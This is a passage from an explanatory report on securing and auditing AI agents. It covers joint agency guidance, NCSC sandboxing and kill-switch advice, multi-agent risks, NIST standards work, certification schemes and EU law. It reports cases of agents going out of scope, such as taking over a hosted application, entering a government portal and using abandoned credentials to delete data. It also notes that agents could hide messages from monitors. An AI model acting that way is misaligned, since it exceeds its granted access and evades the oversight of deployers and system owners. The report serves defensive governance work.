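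The categories also overlap. The agent that turns off security updates has behaved badly, but it could do so only because its login allowed it to change the update settings. An assessor who classifies the incident only as a behaviour problem may retrain the agent without restricting the login's permissions.

### Controls from design to operation

At the design stage, the agencies, like IMDA, want each agent to have its own identity in a register. They add that the organisation should deny access to any agent or cryptographic key that isn't listed. Separate identities let the organisation cut off one agent without disabling the others, and tell from the logs which agent did what. The designers or operators, not the agent, should also decide which actions need a person's approval.

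During development, the agencies recommend testing an agent with different tools, levels of autonomy and environments, including ones with other agents. Testers should collect several responses to the same prompt, because a single response may not reveal everything the agent can do. Agents should use only approved tools, described plainly in a standard format, because agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. The agencies also recommend being able to return an agent to an earlier version that behaved well, though this won't restore records the agent has deleted.

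For moderately risky actions, the agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree. Suppose two agents each wrongly approve 5% of bad payments. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve two or three of every 1,000 bad payments. If they run on the same model and make the same mistakes, both will approve 50. The organisation therefore needs to measure how often the agents make the same mistake before it relies on their agreement. For high-stakes actions, the agencies suggest requiring human approval as well.

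At deployment, an agent's access and autonomy should grow in phases. A shop that starts by letting its agent issue 200 small refunds a day would complete 2,800 in two weeks, close to the 3,000 runs without an attempt that it needs to be confident attempts are rarer than 1 in 1,000. That evidence applies only to the access the agent had during those weeks, so the shop has to start counting again if it then lets the agent edit orders.

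The agencies recommend monitoring an agent's reasoning and actions while it operates, and comparing its own reports with system logs. They want a person to review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. They also advise giving an agent temporary credentials for sensitive actions, and only when it needs them.

The agencies make more than 100 recommendations but rarely specify how an organisation can check that a control works. The last column of this table gives a test for each of the main recommendations.

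| Stage | Control | What it affects | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Identities checked against a register | Agent and connected system | Remove a test agent from the register and confirm that every service refuses it |
| Design | Human approval for costly actions | Agent; also the connected system if it enforces the approval | Request such an action without approval and confirm that it fails |
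| Development | Adversarial testing | Agent, once developers fix the faults | Fewer out-of-scope attempts on tests the developers haven't seen |
| Development | Approved tools and versions | Agent | Offer an unlisted tool and an altered version of a listed one, and confirm that neither runs |
| Deployment | Access that grows in phases | Agent | Enough runs in each phase, counting attempts as well as losses |
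| Deployment | Separate network zones and protected logs | Agent and connected system | Use the agent's login to try to cross zones and edit a log |
| Operation | Permission checks on every request | Connected system | Withdraw a permission during a task and confirm that the next request fails |
| Operation | Continuous monitoring | Agent and connected system, by speeding up the response | Stage a harmless out-of-scope action and time the response |

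An organisation that can't do everything should probably begin with permissions, because limits on access work whatever causes an out-of-scope action.

### Analysing the agent and its systems together

The agencies acknowledge that security risks often come from interactions between components, so examining each component alone isn't enough. They recommend a safety analysis method called System Theoretic Process Analysis. An analyst lists the losses to avoid, then maps who or what controls each process and what information the controller gets back. For each command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow from giving it, not giving it, giving it at the wrong time, or applying it for too long or too short a time.

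Suppose the furniture shop's agent changes a delivery address an hour after the courier has collected the chair. The agent has permission, the database records the change correctly, and the customer is told that the change worked, but the chair still goes to the old address. Separate tests of the agent and the database could both pass, because the fault is that neither has any record of the collection. The shop could have the database refuse late changes, or have the agent check with the courier first.

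This part of the guidance comes closest to a joint assessment. But the agencies put it in a chapter on future risks, written for security practitioners and researchers, so an organisation working through the four stages could easily miss it.

### The British interim advice

The UK's NCSC followed the joint guidance with its own interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI agents had acted outside their scope. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported that formal guidance would eventually replace the interim advice. As of early December 2026, the NCSC doesn't appear to have published that guidance. It has meanwhile advised on related subjects, such as automating cyber defence and resisting attackers' agents.

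According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the August advice is mainly for organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents. The NCSC tells them always to run agents in a sandbox. For particularly risky work, it recommends a disconnected environment with the necessary tools and information already downloaded. Downloading software beforehand could have made the outside connections in OpenAI's and AISI's July tests unnecessary. However, an agent that researches prices or medical spending can't work entirely offline.

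The NCSC sets out four levels of network restriction, ranging from an agent that can connect to anything to one that has no outside network access and runs its model on local machines. A remote model would require the agent to keep a connection open to send it text. A similar scale covers how well the agent's computer is separated from other work, with dedicated hardware as the strictest level. Both scales cover only how the agent is confined, so an organisation still has to check the security of any service the agent is allowed to contact.

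The NCSC advises organisations to block, where possible, any network access they haven't specifically allowed. It also suggests placing a proxy, an intermediary program, between the agent and the systems that need a login. For example, when the agent sends a request to update an address, the proxy adds the password and forwards the request. The agent never receives the password, so it can't leak or reuse it, but it can still request anything the password permits.

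During long tasks, the software around the model may shorten earlier text to make room for new text, and an instruction such as "don't change the live database" could disappear. The NCSC therefore suggests repeating critical instructions, but warns organisations not to rely on prompts alone.

### Helping strangers identify an agent

According to Professional Security's account of the advice, an organisation should make its agent's traffic as easy as possible for others to recognise. Turner describes two emerging methods. One is to send requests from internet addresses that support reverse lookups, which turn a numerical address into a name if whoever controls the address has published one. The other is to put identifying information in the request itself.

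Suppose the furniture shop's agent checks fabric prices overnight and sends a small mill's website so many requests that it slows down. If the requests come from an anonymous address at a cloud provider, the mill can block the address or complain to the provider. If the address leads to the shop's name and telephone number, the mill can ask the shop to stop the agent and search its own logs for everything else the agent did. The mill can do all of this without having agreed to the connection or even heard of the shop before.

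Identification would have helped Hugging Face, which detected its intruder but didn't know for days who was running it. It would have helped less in the Medicare portal breach, because Services Australia hadn't noticed anything to investigate.

The labels must also be reliable. Anyone can write a company's name in a request, so a thief could pose as the shop's agent. A reverse lookup is harder to fake if the website's owner also checks that the name leads back to the same address. The deployer's network should add the label, because an agent that writes its own requests could leave it out. Even then, the label is lost if the agent works through someone else's computer, as OpenAI's agents did when they took over an application hosted on Modal.

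A deployer may also have a reason not to label its traffic. Websites can more easily block an agent they recognise, so a deployer that labels its traffic may get less access than one that stays anonymous. The NCSC's advice is voluntary and doesn't remove this disadvantage.

System owners need other defences against agents that don't identify themselves. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November, is about criminals who use sets of agents built for security testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch had tracked 10,848 services running such tools. The NCSC found that the tools mostly exploit easy targets, such as leaked passwords and badly configured systems.

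The NCSC recommends detailed logs, limits on how many requests an account can make, and tests that distinguish people from automated visitors. It also suggests planting decoys, such as a false password where no legitimate user would look. A decoy can alert the system's owner to an agent's presence, whether the agent belongs to a criminal or to a company whose research task has gone wrong. These measures protect the connected system without the deployer's cooperation, although the NCSC designed them for deliberate attacks.

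### Stopping an agent at once

The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" as soon as they detect or hear of an incident. Closing the agent's program may not be enough, because the agent may have started a script that keeps running or passed work to another agent. Turner reports that organisations may also need to cut network access quickly and interrupt communication between the agents and their model. This would stop any running script from reaching other systems and stop the agents from choosing new actions.

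Stopping the agent may not stop work it has already started elsewhere, such as a payment the bank has accepted or a program the agent installed on a supplier's server. The deployer should also cancel the agent's credentials and contact the owners of any systems it has used. A record of the agent's connections makes this much faster.

If it takes ten minutes to find someone with the login needed to stop an agent, an agent that sends a request every two seconds will send 300 requests in that time. An organisation can test its response by starting a harmless task, raising an unannounced alarm and measuring the time until the agent's last outgoing request. It should repeat the test at night and with several agents running. It should also check the state of interrupted tasks, because stopping an agent halfway could leave a customer with a cancelled order and no refund.

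The NCSC suggests starting autonomous work during office hours and extending it to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. This is sensible while stopping an agent depends largely on people. But the mill in the earlier example can't stop the shop's agent even during office hours, so it needs a contact who can. AI minister Kanishka Narayan has also announced in a speech that the British government is developing ways to contain agent incidents and support those affected (Professional Security, *Minister on AI, comment*).

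### When agents pass work to one another

When several agents share a task, it is harder to stop them, monitor them and assign responsibility. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 10 August 2026) examines these problems for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, concentrating on failures that arise from interactions between agents.

Agents can generate work faster than people can review it, which strains human oversight. If a clerk gives an agent one instruction, and it divides the job among five others that each request approval four times, people have 20 decisions to make. Monitoring also becomes less reliable. Reid and colleagues warn that agents could hide messages in ordinary text or gradually start communicating in ways people can't understand. Testing each agent alone won't reveal failures that occur only when agents interact.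 Reid and colleagues identify the evaluation of whole groups as a gap in current methods, along with standards for identifying agents.

The joint guidance also raises the problem of accountability. If one agent retrieves an invoice, another interprets it and a third approves the payment, the payment may be wrong even though each agent did its part as instructed. The organisation needs a record of how the invoice passed through all three agents and what information each received. Under Singapore's division of duties between teams, the organisation would still know who is responsible for the payment process, even if nobody could immediately explain the error.

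Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, according to the least common governance that the interacting agents can be assumed to share.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | At the furniture shop | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | The shop's refund agent asks its stock agent about a chair | The shop |
| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on common rules | The shop's agent books deliveries with couriers' agents on a shared platform | Each organisation for its own agent, and all of them through the rules |
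| Open environments | No central authority | The shop's agent bargains with an unknown buyer's agent | The shop for its own agent; otherwise public infrastructure and collective action |

The tier depends on the weakest shared governance. If nine of the shop's agents communicate only with each other but a tenth negotiates with outside parties and passes on what they tell it, the shop can't treat the group as fully under its control. Each tier adds risks and controls to those of the tier before it, so the shop still needs its internal controls when it joins a shared platform.

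A tier shows who has the power to act, but not whether they will use it well. OpenAI governed all of the roughly 1,200 agents that shared a message board in July, which would put them in the singular tier, but it failed to stop them in time. The tiers also describe relations between agents, so they don't fit the Medicare breach, in which one agent entered an ordinary website. An organisation could extend the same question to websites by asking which rules, if any, it has agreed with their owners.

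### When to decline

In the joint guidance, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also recommend considering simpler solutions, including dropping repetitive processes that have little value. The shop might find that it doesn't need an agent because customers could change their own delivery addresses through a form.

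However, the same agencies note that agents already support critical work in infrastructure and defence, and they recommend controls for high-stakes actions. These controls seem meant for organisations that already use agents for more than low-risk tasks, and as a precaution for everyone else, because an agent can go beyond the task it was given. They could also be read as permission to go beyond low-risk tasks, but that reading is less natural.

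The NCSC's August advice is more permissive. An organisation decides how much autonomy the task needs and how much risk it can accept, then adds safeguards if the possible consequences exceed that risk. Even high-risk work may proceed with stronger isolation and human oversight. The NCSC's May guidance, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, described agents as most promising for tasks that are "repetitive, well-understood and low risk", and advised organisations to start small. Reid and colleagues give no general cut-off for deployment, but ask an organisation to identify its tier and the controls available there before deciding whether to deploy.

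The stricter rule is probably the better starting point for a small company, because a company that can't test its sandbox or stop an agent at night has little basis for accepting more risk. But the company still has to predict which tasks are low-risk. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC's Dave Chismon calls for more research into how to prove that supposedly low-risk actions really are. He was discussing automated defence, but the same problem applies to a statistics search that ends in a government portal.

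None of these documents measures how often agents go out of scope with the recommended controls in place, how much harm any single control prevents, or how many of the systems an agent might reach are weak enough for it to get into. The joint guidance says that small changes in wording can alter test results and that current tests only partly reflect real conditions.

The British government plans to examine how to identify and report near misses as well as serious incidents, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*. Near-miss reports could help show how often agents make attempts that fail, but they would cover only the attempts that somebody noticed.

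## Standards, certificates and audits: what each one examines

The security agencies tell organisations which controls to adopt, but a customer or insurer usually wants proof that those controls exist and work. The proof tends to be a certificate, an auditor's report or a test by an outside firm. Each depends on written criteria for what to check, and people have barely begun to write them for agents.

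### NIST's three projects

US federal agencies often have to follow NIST's guidance, and many companies adopt it voluntarily. Three NIST projects concern agents, but none had produced criteria for auditing an agent by early December 2026.

| Project | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Encourage industry standards and shared protocols for agents, and do research on them | Launched in February 2026; the first requests for comment closed in March and April |
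| Agent identity and authorisation | Work out how existing ways of identifying users and granting access apply to agents | Summary of comments published; scope undecided |
| Security-control overlays | Adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls to AI | Outline for predictive AI published in January 2026; no draft for agents |

Under the first project, NIST looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines to help industry fill them. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) also promises security evaluations that would let consumers compare products. Those could help an auditor a great deal, because agents given the same test would have comparable results. But NIST also wants the initiative to spread the use of agents and strengthen US dominance in AI, and these aims may conflict if an evaluation shows that a popular agent is unsafe.

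The second project belongs to NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems for organisations to copy. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked for comments on a possible project. By mid-November the centre was still taking comments and hadn't decided whether to build a demonstration, according to NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

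The most practical result so far is *Back to the Future*, a blog post in which NIST staff Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argue that agents are reviving access problems that security staff have fought for decades, starting with shared passwords. Suppose the clerk at the furniture shop lets the agent use her login, and the database log shows 900 address changes in her name. An auditor can't tell which changes she made, and so can't count the agent's out-of-scope actions. Like Singapore's regulator and the security agencies, Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identity.

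That is harder when customers bring their own agents. If a shopper gives an agent her password, the shop's website cannot distinguish the agent from her. The FIDO standards group is working on agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but the work is at an early stage.

Fisher and Galluzzo also point to existing ways of making access tokens safer. One of them, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, requires a program to prove with each request that it holds a secret key, so a copied token is useless by itself. If Salesforce had required this of Drift, the thieves would have needed Drift's keys as well as its tokens. They had already reached Drift's cloud systems, so they might have obtained both.

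Another method, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token describe a specific action. For example, a token could permit a refund of up to $40 on one order, whereas an ordinary token might permit refunds in general. An auditor can check that limit by using the token to request a $41 refund.

Checking permissions this way shows what an agent's login allows, which may be less than the agent can do. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that even an agent with strictly limited access may exploit a flaw or, like PocketOS's agent, find abandoned credentials.

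### One control, rewritten for AI

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers topics ranging from passwords to power supplies. An overlay adapts it to one kind of technology. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can select or modify controls, add guidance, or fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to scan for flaws. NIST plans overlays for several uses of AI, including agents that work alone and agents that work in groups. NIST doesn't require organisations to use them.

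Least privilege is control AC-06 in the catalogue. It applies to people and to programs that act for a user, so on a plain reading it already covers agents. In its January outline, NIST (2026) adapts the control to predictive AI, which forecasts events such as when a machine will need repair. The outline does not change the requirement, but it explains that least privilege applies to non-human identities, including AI agents, and that an organisation should consider giving each part of an AI system its own identity, with access only to particular data.

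NIST hasn't published a version for agents, so the last row of this table is a guess at what one could add.

| Version | What it asks for | How an auditor could check it at the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | People and programs have only the access their work needs | Compare the clerk's permissions with her job |
| Outline for predictive AI | The same, with separate identities and access limited to particular data | Confirm that the software that forecasts chair sales can't read customers' addresses |
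| Possible version for an agent | The same, with access that ends when the task does | Let the agent finish one address change, then try another with the same login |

Other controls change more, including the one on vulnerability scanning. The catalogue lets each organisation decide how often to scan. For predictive AI, NIST suggests scanning at deployment, at regular intervals, and after any significant change to the model or its data pipeline. It also warns that a minor configuration change could significantly alter a model's behaviour. The same reasoning would apply to a refund agent whose supplier replaces the model.

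The outline also recommends detecting unauthorised commands that fail, because an attacker can learn from the system's response. NIST has in mind people who attack a model, but the argument applies equally to an agent that repeatedly attempts actions it isn't permitted to take, so an auditor should want the log to include its failed attempts.

NIST has proposed including control CA-03, which covers exchanges of information with other systems. Under the catalogue's version, an organisation approves such exchanges through agreements that record each side's responsibilities. This works well for the shop's courier, but not for a fabric supplier's website that the agent opens once to check a price, because the shop has no agreement with the site's owner. If NIST carries the control over to agents, it will have to decide whether agents may visit such sites at all.

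The overlays also assume that an organisation already runs a cybersecurity programme and has NIST's standard controls for a system of moderate importance. The standard controls would cover the organisation's systems and an overlay would cover the agent, so using both would come close to a joint assessment. A business without the standard controls would get much less from an overlay.

NIST is behind schedule. It first aimed to publish a public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, and then, in January, aimed for April to June 2026. In early December, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed nothing later than the January outline. Agents come last in the planned series, which NIST intends to finish in 2027 if it has the resources. (The project's title changed in October because an executive order tells federal departments to write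 "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so the same work appears under two names.)

### Certificates, reports and tests

A company that wants assurance about an agent's supplier today has to rely on schemes that mostly weren't written for agents. Two are international standards for how an organisation manages itself. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier checks that the organisation has policies for AI, makes people responsible for them, assesses the risks of its AI systems and corrects problems. An ISO/IEC 27001 certifier checks much the same for information security, where the organisation chooses its controls but has to justify leaving out any on the standard's list.

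Both certificates cover only the scope that the organisation defines. A supplier could truthfully advertise an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers its head office and data centre but not the agent it launched last month. The buyer has to read the scope statement to find out whether the agent is covered.

SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a service company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company can add other subjects, such as privacy. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on the design of the controls at a single date. A Type 2 report is much more useful because it also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. It lists the auditor's tests and any failures.

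Auditors often test a sample. Suppose a company requires a person to approve every large refund, but 1% go through without approval. If an auditor picks 25 of these refunds at random, there is a 78% chance that all 25 were approved. The auditor could instead test the payment system directly, by requesting a large refund without approval and checking whether the system refuses it.

A SOC 2 report can also leave out the company's own suppliers, and it usually lists controls that customers have to provide. A report on the refund agent's supplier might therefore exclude the company that provides the model and list restricting the agent's login as the shop's responsibility. If the shop thinks the supplier is doing this, the login will stay unrestricted even though the report is accurate.

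A technical test examines a working system. CREST, a non-profit body that accredits cybersecurity firms, launched a standard for testing AI systems in August 2026. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the standard covers the whole system around a model, including instructions, memory, tools, the software that coordinates them, and downstream systems that the AI's output affects. This scope suits an agent better than that of either ISO standard, because the tester has to look at what the agent is connected to.

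CREST accredits the testing firm, not the system it tests. Its assessors examine the firm's expertise, methods, quality controls and evidence. According to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, a firm must also hold CREST's accreditation for ordinary penetration testing or apply for both together. The accreditation helps the shop choose a competent tester, but it still has to decide what to test and for how long.

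A buyer could also confuse this accreditation with one that CREST launched in July, which covers how testing firms use AI in their own work. In CREST's research, 69% of penetration testing providers already used AI, and 85% expected clients to demand more openness about it (Simpson, 2026). A firm may use AI responsibly and still know little about testing somebody else's agent. If the firm brings its own agent into the shop's network, the shop has a second agent to assess. Agents targeted a real software project in the British government's July test, so the shop has good reason to ask how the firm will contain its agent.

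| Assurance | What the assessor examines | What it establishes about an agent | What it establishes about connected systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the organisation manages AI | Somebody is responsible for assessing its risks, if it is in scope | Little directly |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | How the organisation manages information security | Little, unless the organisation treats the agent as part of its systems | The organisation manages the security of its own systems, if they are in scope |
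| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Whether particular controls worked over a period | Whether the controls on its access worked, if the auditor tested them | The same for the company's own service; its suppliers may be left out |
| Test by a CREST-accredited firm | A working system, within the agreed scope | How it behaved during the test | Weaknesses in the systems that the firm had permission to test |

Tomkiel (2026), in *How a Penetration Test Builds Customer Trust & Strengthens ISO 42001 Certification*, argues that an AI management certificate isn't always enough by itself. Schellman, the firm that first published his article, does such assessments, so it benefits if companies buy a test as well as a certificate. Tomkiel is still right, because a well-run organisation can have a flaw that nobody has found. A test isn't enough by itself either, because a clean result doesn't show that anyone will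 be responsible for the agent six months later.

### What all of them would leave unknown

Suppose the refund agent's supplier holds both ISO certificates and a SOC 2 Type 2 report, and a CREST-accredited firm has tested the agent in 500 runs without seeing an out-of-scope attempt. The shop would have good evidence that the supplier is competent, but it still wouldn't know how often the agent goes out of scope.

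With no attempts in 500 runs, the shop can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.6%. The agent handles 200 refunds a day, so there could still be more than one attempt a day. This estimate also assumes that the test resembled the shop's real complaints, but a test designed to find security flaws may not include an angry customer with a half-finished refund.

The shop also wouldn't know whether its own payment account would block a bad refund. The supplier's tester probably used a test account with limits the supplier chose. The shop may have given the agent a login with more permissions because the first one kept producing errors.

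The shop also wouldn't know which systems the agent actually uses, because the test's scope lists only the connections that somebody remembered. If the agent has begun checking courier websites to see whether a returned chair has arrived, no certificate covers those sites, and their owners have had no chance to report a problem.

The documents also go out of date at different rates. The ISO certificates normally last three years, with a check each year, while a SOC 2 report covers a period that has already ended. If the supplier replaces the model a week after the test, the shop's test of the agent is outdated even though the certificate for the supplier's management is still current.

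### Whether SOC 2 can cover an agent

One objection to using SOC 2 for agents is that an auditor compares a company's controls with a description written in advance. Ordinary software follows the same steps each time, so an auditor who checks a few cases can reasonably expect the rest to be similar. An agent may take different steps on the same request. A control that worked for the 25 refunds in a sample might be irrelevant to the 26th if the agent sends a gift card instead.

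An auditor can test the limits a company sets in advance on what an agent can do, without having to predict the agent's behavior. For example, if the payment system never refunds more than the customer paid, that limit holds whatever the agent was trying to do. Ordinary software enforces the limit, and auditors have long experience of testing such software.

The reply is persuasive for the actions the limits cover, but the limits may not cover every harmful action. If the shop limited refunds but forgot that the same login could issue gift cards, an auditor could test the refund limit thoroughly, find no failures and miss the loss through gift cards. Likewise, an auditor who accepted the PocketOS founder's description of his token would have missed that it could delete data, unless they tried a deletion.

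A company can also set limits on a sequence of actions, such as reading one client's prices and then writing to that client's rival. An auditor can test such a limit by staging the sequence, but both the limit and the test depend on someone having thought of the sequence beforehand.

SOC 2 seems adequate for checking the limits on a company's own service, provided the auditor tries to break them as well as inspecting records. It is a poor source for how often an agent attempts actions it isn't allowed to take, since a report can be clean while the payment system blocks the agent fifty times a day. It also can't establish much about systems the company doesn't control. For example, OpenAI could have passed an audit of limits on access to its own customers' data while its agent was inside the Medicare portal.

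### What developers disclose

A buyer could fill some of these gaps if developers published their test results, but most don't. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, documents 30 prominent agents. Its researchers used public information and wrote to the developers. They found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

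These figures measure disclosure, so they don't show how many of the 25 agents went untested. A developer may test thoroughly and keep the results private, perhaps because they would help an attacker. Unless the developer shares them under a confidentiality agreement, a buyer is in much the same position as if the agent were untested. A bank can probably get such an agreement, but the furniture shop probably can't.

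Published results may also describe the model and not the agent. A developer that builds a shopping agent on another company's model can point to that company's safety report, but the tests in it may have used different tools and instructions. A shop buying the agent needs results for the agent itself.

### The evidence a joint audit would need

A joint audit would bring together records that different people hold, and would test them against one another.

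| Evidence | Who holds it | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of agents, with the model, owner and connections of each | Deployer | Agents or connections that are missing from the list |
| Permissions | Deployer and system owners | Access beyond the task, and stray logins in anything the agent can read |
| Test results | Developer, deployer and outside testers | Attempts as well as losses, on the current model with its current access |
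| Logs | Deployer, model supplier and system owners | Actions that appear in one log but not in another |
| System owners' findings | Each system owner | Known weaknesses, refused requests, and how quickly staff noticed and repaired any damage |

At the furniture shop, the auditor might begin by comparing the inventory with the payment provider's list of active logins. This can reveal a login that inspecting the known agents would miss. If the inventory lists three agents and the provider lists four logins, the fourth may belong to a product that the shop tried last spring and forgot.

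Next, the auditor could compare the agent's log with the provider's for the same month to find discrepancies that neither log shows alone. Suppose the agent's log shows 6,000 refund requests, of which the provider accepted 5,940 and refused 60. The provider's log shows 5,946 payments and 75 refusals. The six extra payments could be duplicates that the agent issued when a confirmation was slow. The 15 extra refusals are requests that never reached the agent's log, perhaps because the agent ran a script. Somebody has to read the refusals to tell out-of-scope attempts from ordinary failures, such as a customer's card having expired.

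The auditor should also repeat the shop's pre-launch tests of the agent and its login, and measure how long the staff take to restore a deleted order.

System owners' findings are the hardest evidence to get. The shop can supply findings on its own systems, but the payment provider is unlikely to hand over a full list of its weaknesses, which would help a thief. It might confirm when it was last tested and whether any unfixed flaw affects the kind of login the agent uses. It could also share, at little risk, the requests it has refused from the shop's account.

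An auditor can't test the security of a stranger's website and may get no answer from its owner. But the deployer has network logs showing which sites the agent visited and which ones refused it access, and may have complaints in its inbox. In OpenAI's case, an auditor could have asked for the list of more than 100 organisations the company had notified, then asked some of them what they found.

An auditor who can't examine a connection, such as the one to the courier's old website, should list it in the report as unexamined. The shop could then decide whether the agent needs that site or whether a person can check the courier's deliveries once a day. If the report leaves the site out, readers will naturally assume that it was fine.

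## European Union law and British financial supervision

Certification is voluntary, but European Union law requires many companies to assess risks, secure their systems and report incidents. The AI Act governs AI models and systems. The NIS2 Directive covers the security of organisations in sectors such as energy, health, cloud computing and public administration. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks and other financial firms, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, such as installed software and connected devices. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies whenever an incident involves personal data.

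Britain has left the EU and has no general AI law. Its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, applies its existing rules to AI agents.

### How EU law divides the subject

The AI Act places some duties on developers of general-purpose models. These are strictest for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must test such a model, including by attacking it, reduce serious risks that it could spread across the EU, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Under Article 2, the Act covers developers that offer their models in the EU wherever they are based, including in San Francisco. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article with this year's changes marked.

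Other duties apply to AI systems with high-risk uses, such as judging whether a person can repay a loan. The company that develops such a system must manage its risks throughout its life and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the developer's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and monitor the results. Before a bank uses AI to judge creditworthiness, it must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights.

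| Law | Risk assessment | Security | Suppliers | Incident reporting | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Article 55(1)(a) and (b) | Article 55(1)(d) | Article 53(1)(b), on information for companies that build on the model | Article 55(1)(c) | Since August 2025; from August 2027 for models already on sale then |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Article 9; Article 27 for some deployers | Article 15 | Article 25 | Article 73; Article 26(5) for deployers | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
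| NIS2 | Article 21(2)(a) | Article 21 | Article 21(2)(d) and 21(3) | Article 23 | Through national laws, due by October 2024 |
| DORA | Articles 6 and 8 | Article 9 | Articles 28 to 30 | Article 19 | Since January 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Article 13(2) | Article 13(1) and Annex I | Article 13(5) | Article 14 | Reporting since September 2026; most of the rest from December 2027 |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the model duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

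The high-risk duties for many systems were due to start on the same day, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties were due to start, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in other products, as De Smedt (2026) explained in *Digital Omnibus On AI* when negotiators reached a provisional deal in May. For the 16 months until December 2027, the Commission can therefore fine a developer for testing its model badly, but nobody has to meet the high-risk requirements for a loan agent built on that model.

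### A bank's agent merges the wrong customers

Suppose a Dutch bank builds an agent on an American company's model and asks it to merge duplicate customer records in a supplier's cloud software. The bank tells the agent to merge two records only if they have the same tax number. At 8am on a Tuesday, the agent merges 3,000 pairs of records that belong to different people with the same name. The supplier's software accepts the merges because the agent's login allows them.

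The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by what they are for. Software that scores loan applicants is on the high-risk list even if it can only read records, while an agent that tidies records is not, although it can alter every one of them. This classification makes sense for a law concerned with unfair decisions about people, but it is a poor guide to how much damage an agent could do.

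DORA applies however the agent is classified. Article 8 requires the bank to identify its systems and the links between them, and to assess the risks of each major change, which would plausibly include giving an agent permission to merge customer records. Article 28 requires the bank to assess a technology supplier before signing a contract. If the service supports a critical or important function, Article 30 also requires the contract to give the bank a right to inspect and audit the supplier. Unlike the furniture shop with its courier, the bank therefore has a legal basis for examining the records software.

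The table shows who must do what in this case. Duties marked "classification" depend on the kind of model, system, product or organisation involved, and those marked "severity" depend on how serious the risk or incident is.

| Who, and under which law | What to assess beforehand | Whom to tell, and by when | What the duties depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, DORA | The agent, the records system and both suppliers | Its financial supervisor: within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major and normally within 24 hours of noticing it; an update within 72 hours of the first notice; a final report within a month of the update | Severity, for reporting |
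| Bank, GDPR | Effects on customers' privacy, if the risk is likely to be high | The data protection authority within 72 hours; customers without undue delay if the risk to them is high | Severity |
| Bank, AI Act, from December 2027 | Risks of the system and effects on fundamental rights, if the agent also judges creditworthiness | The market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days | Classification and severity |
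| Software supplier, NIS2 | Security of its own service and suppliers | The national authority or cyber response team: a warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours, a final report a month later | Classification and, for reporting, severity |
| Software supplier, Cyber Resilience Act | Security of the product, from December 2027, if the bank installs it on its own computers | The national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency: 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | Classification; for reporting, a severe incident or an exploited flaw |
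| Model company, AI Act | Systemic risks of the model | The Commission's AI Office, without undue delay | Classification and, for reporting, severity |

The bank's staff notice the merges at 10am. At 4pm they realise that separating the records will take until Thursday, and classify the incident as major. They have to notify the financial supervisor by 8pm. They must also notify the data protection authority by 10am on Friday, because the merged records may let one customer see another's balance.

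To count as "major", the incident must affect critical services, such as payments that rely on the records. Unless an outsider has broken in maliciously, it must usually meet at least two further conditions. The damage to the data would probably meet one. A duration of more than 24 hours would meet another, as would costs above €100,000. The 6,000 affected customers wouldn't meet the customer threshold, which is 10% of those using the service or 100,000 people.

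If the bank had good backups and separated the records by lunchtime for €20,000, it might not have to report the incident to the financial supervisor, even though the agent had behaved just as badly. The supervisor therefore hears about a bank that recovered slowly, but not necessarily about another bank whose agent made the same mistake. This is reasonable for a law about keeping banks running, but much less useful for learning how often agents act outside their scope.

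### Who might never hear about it

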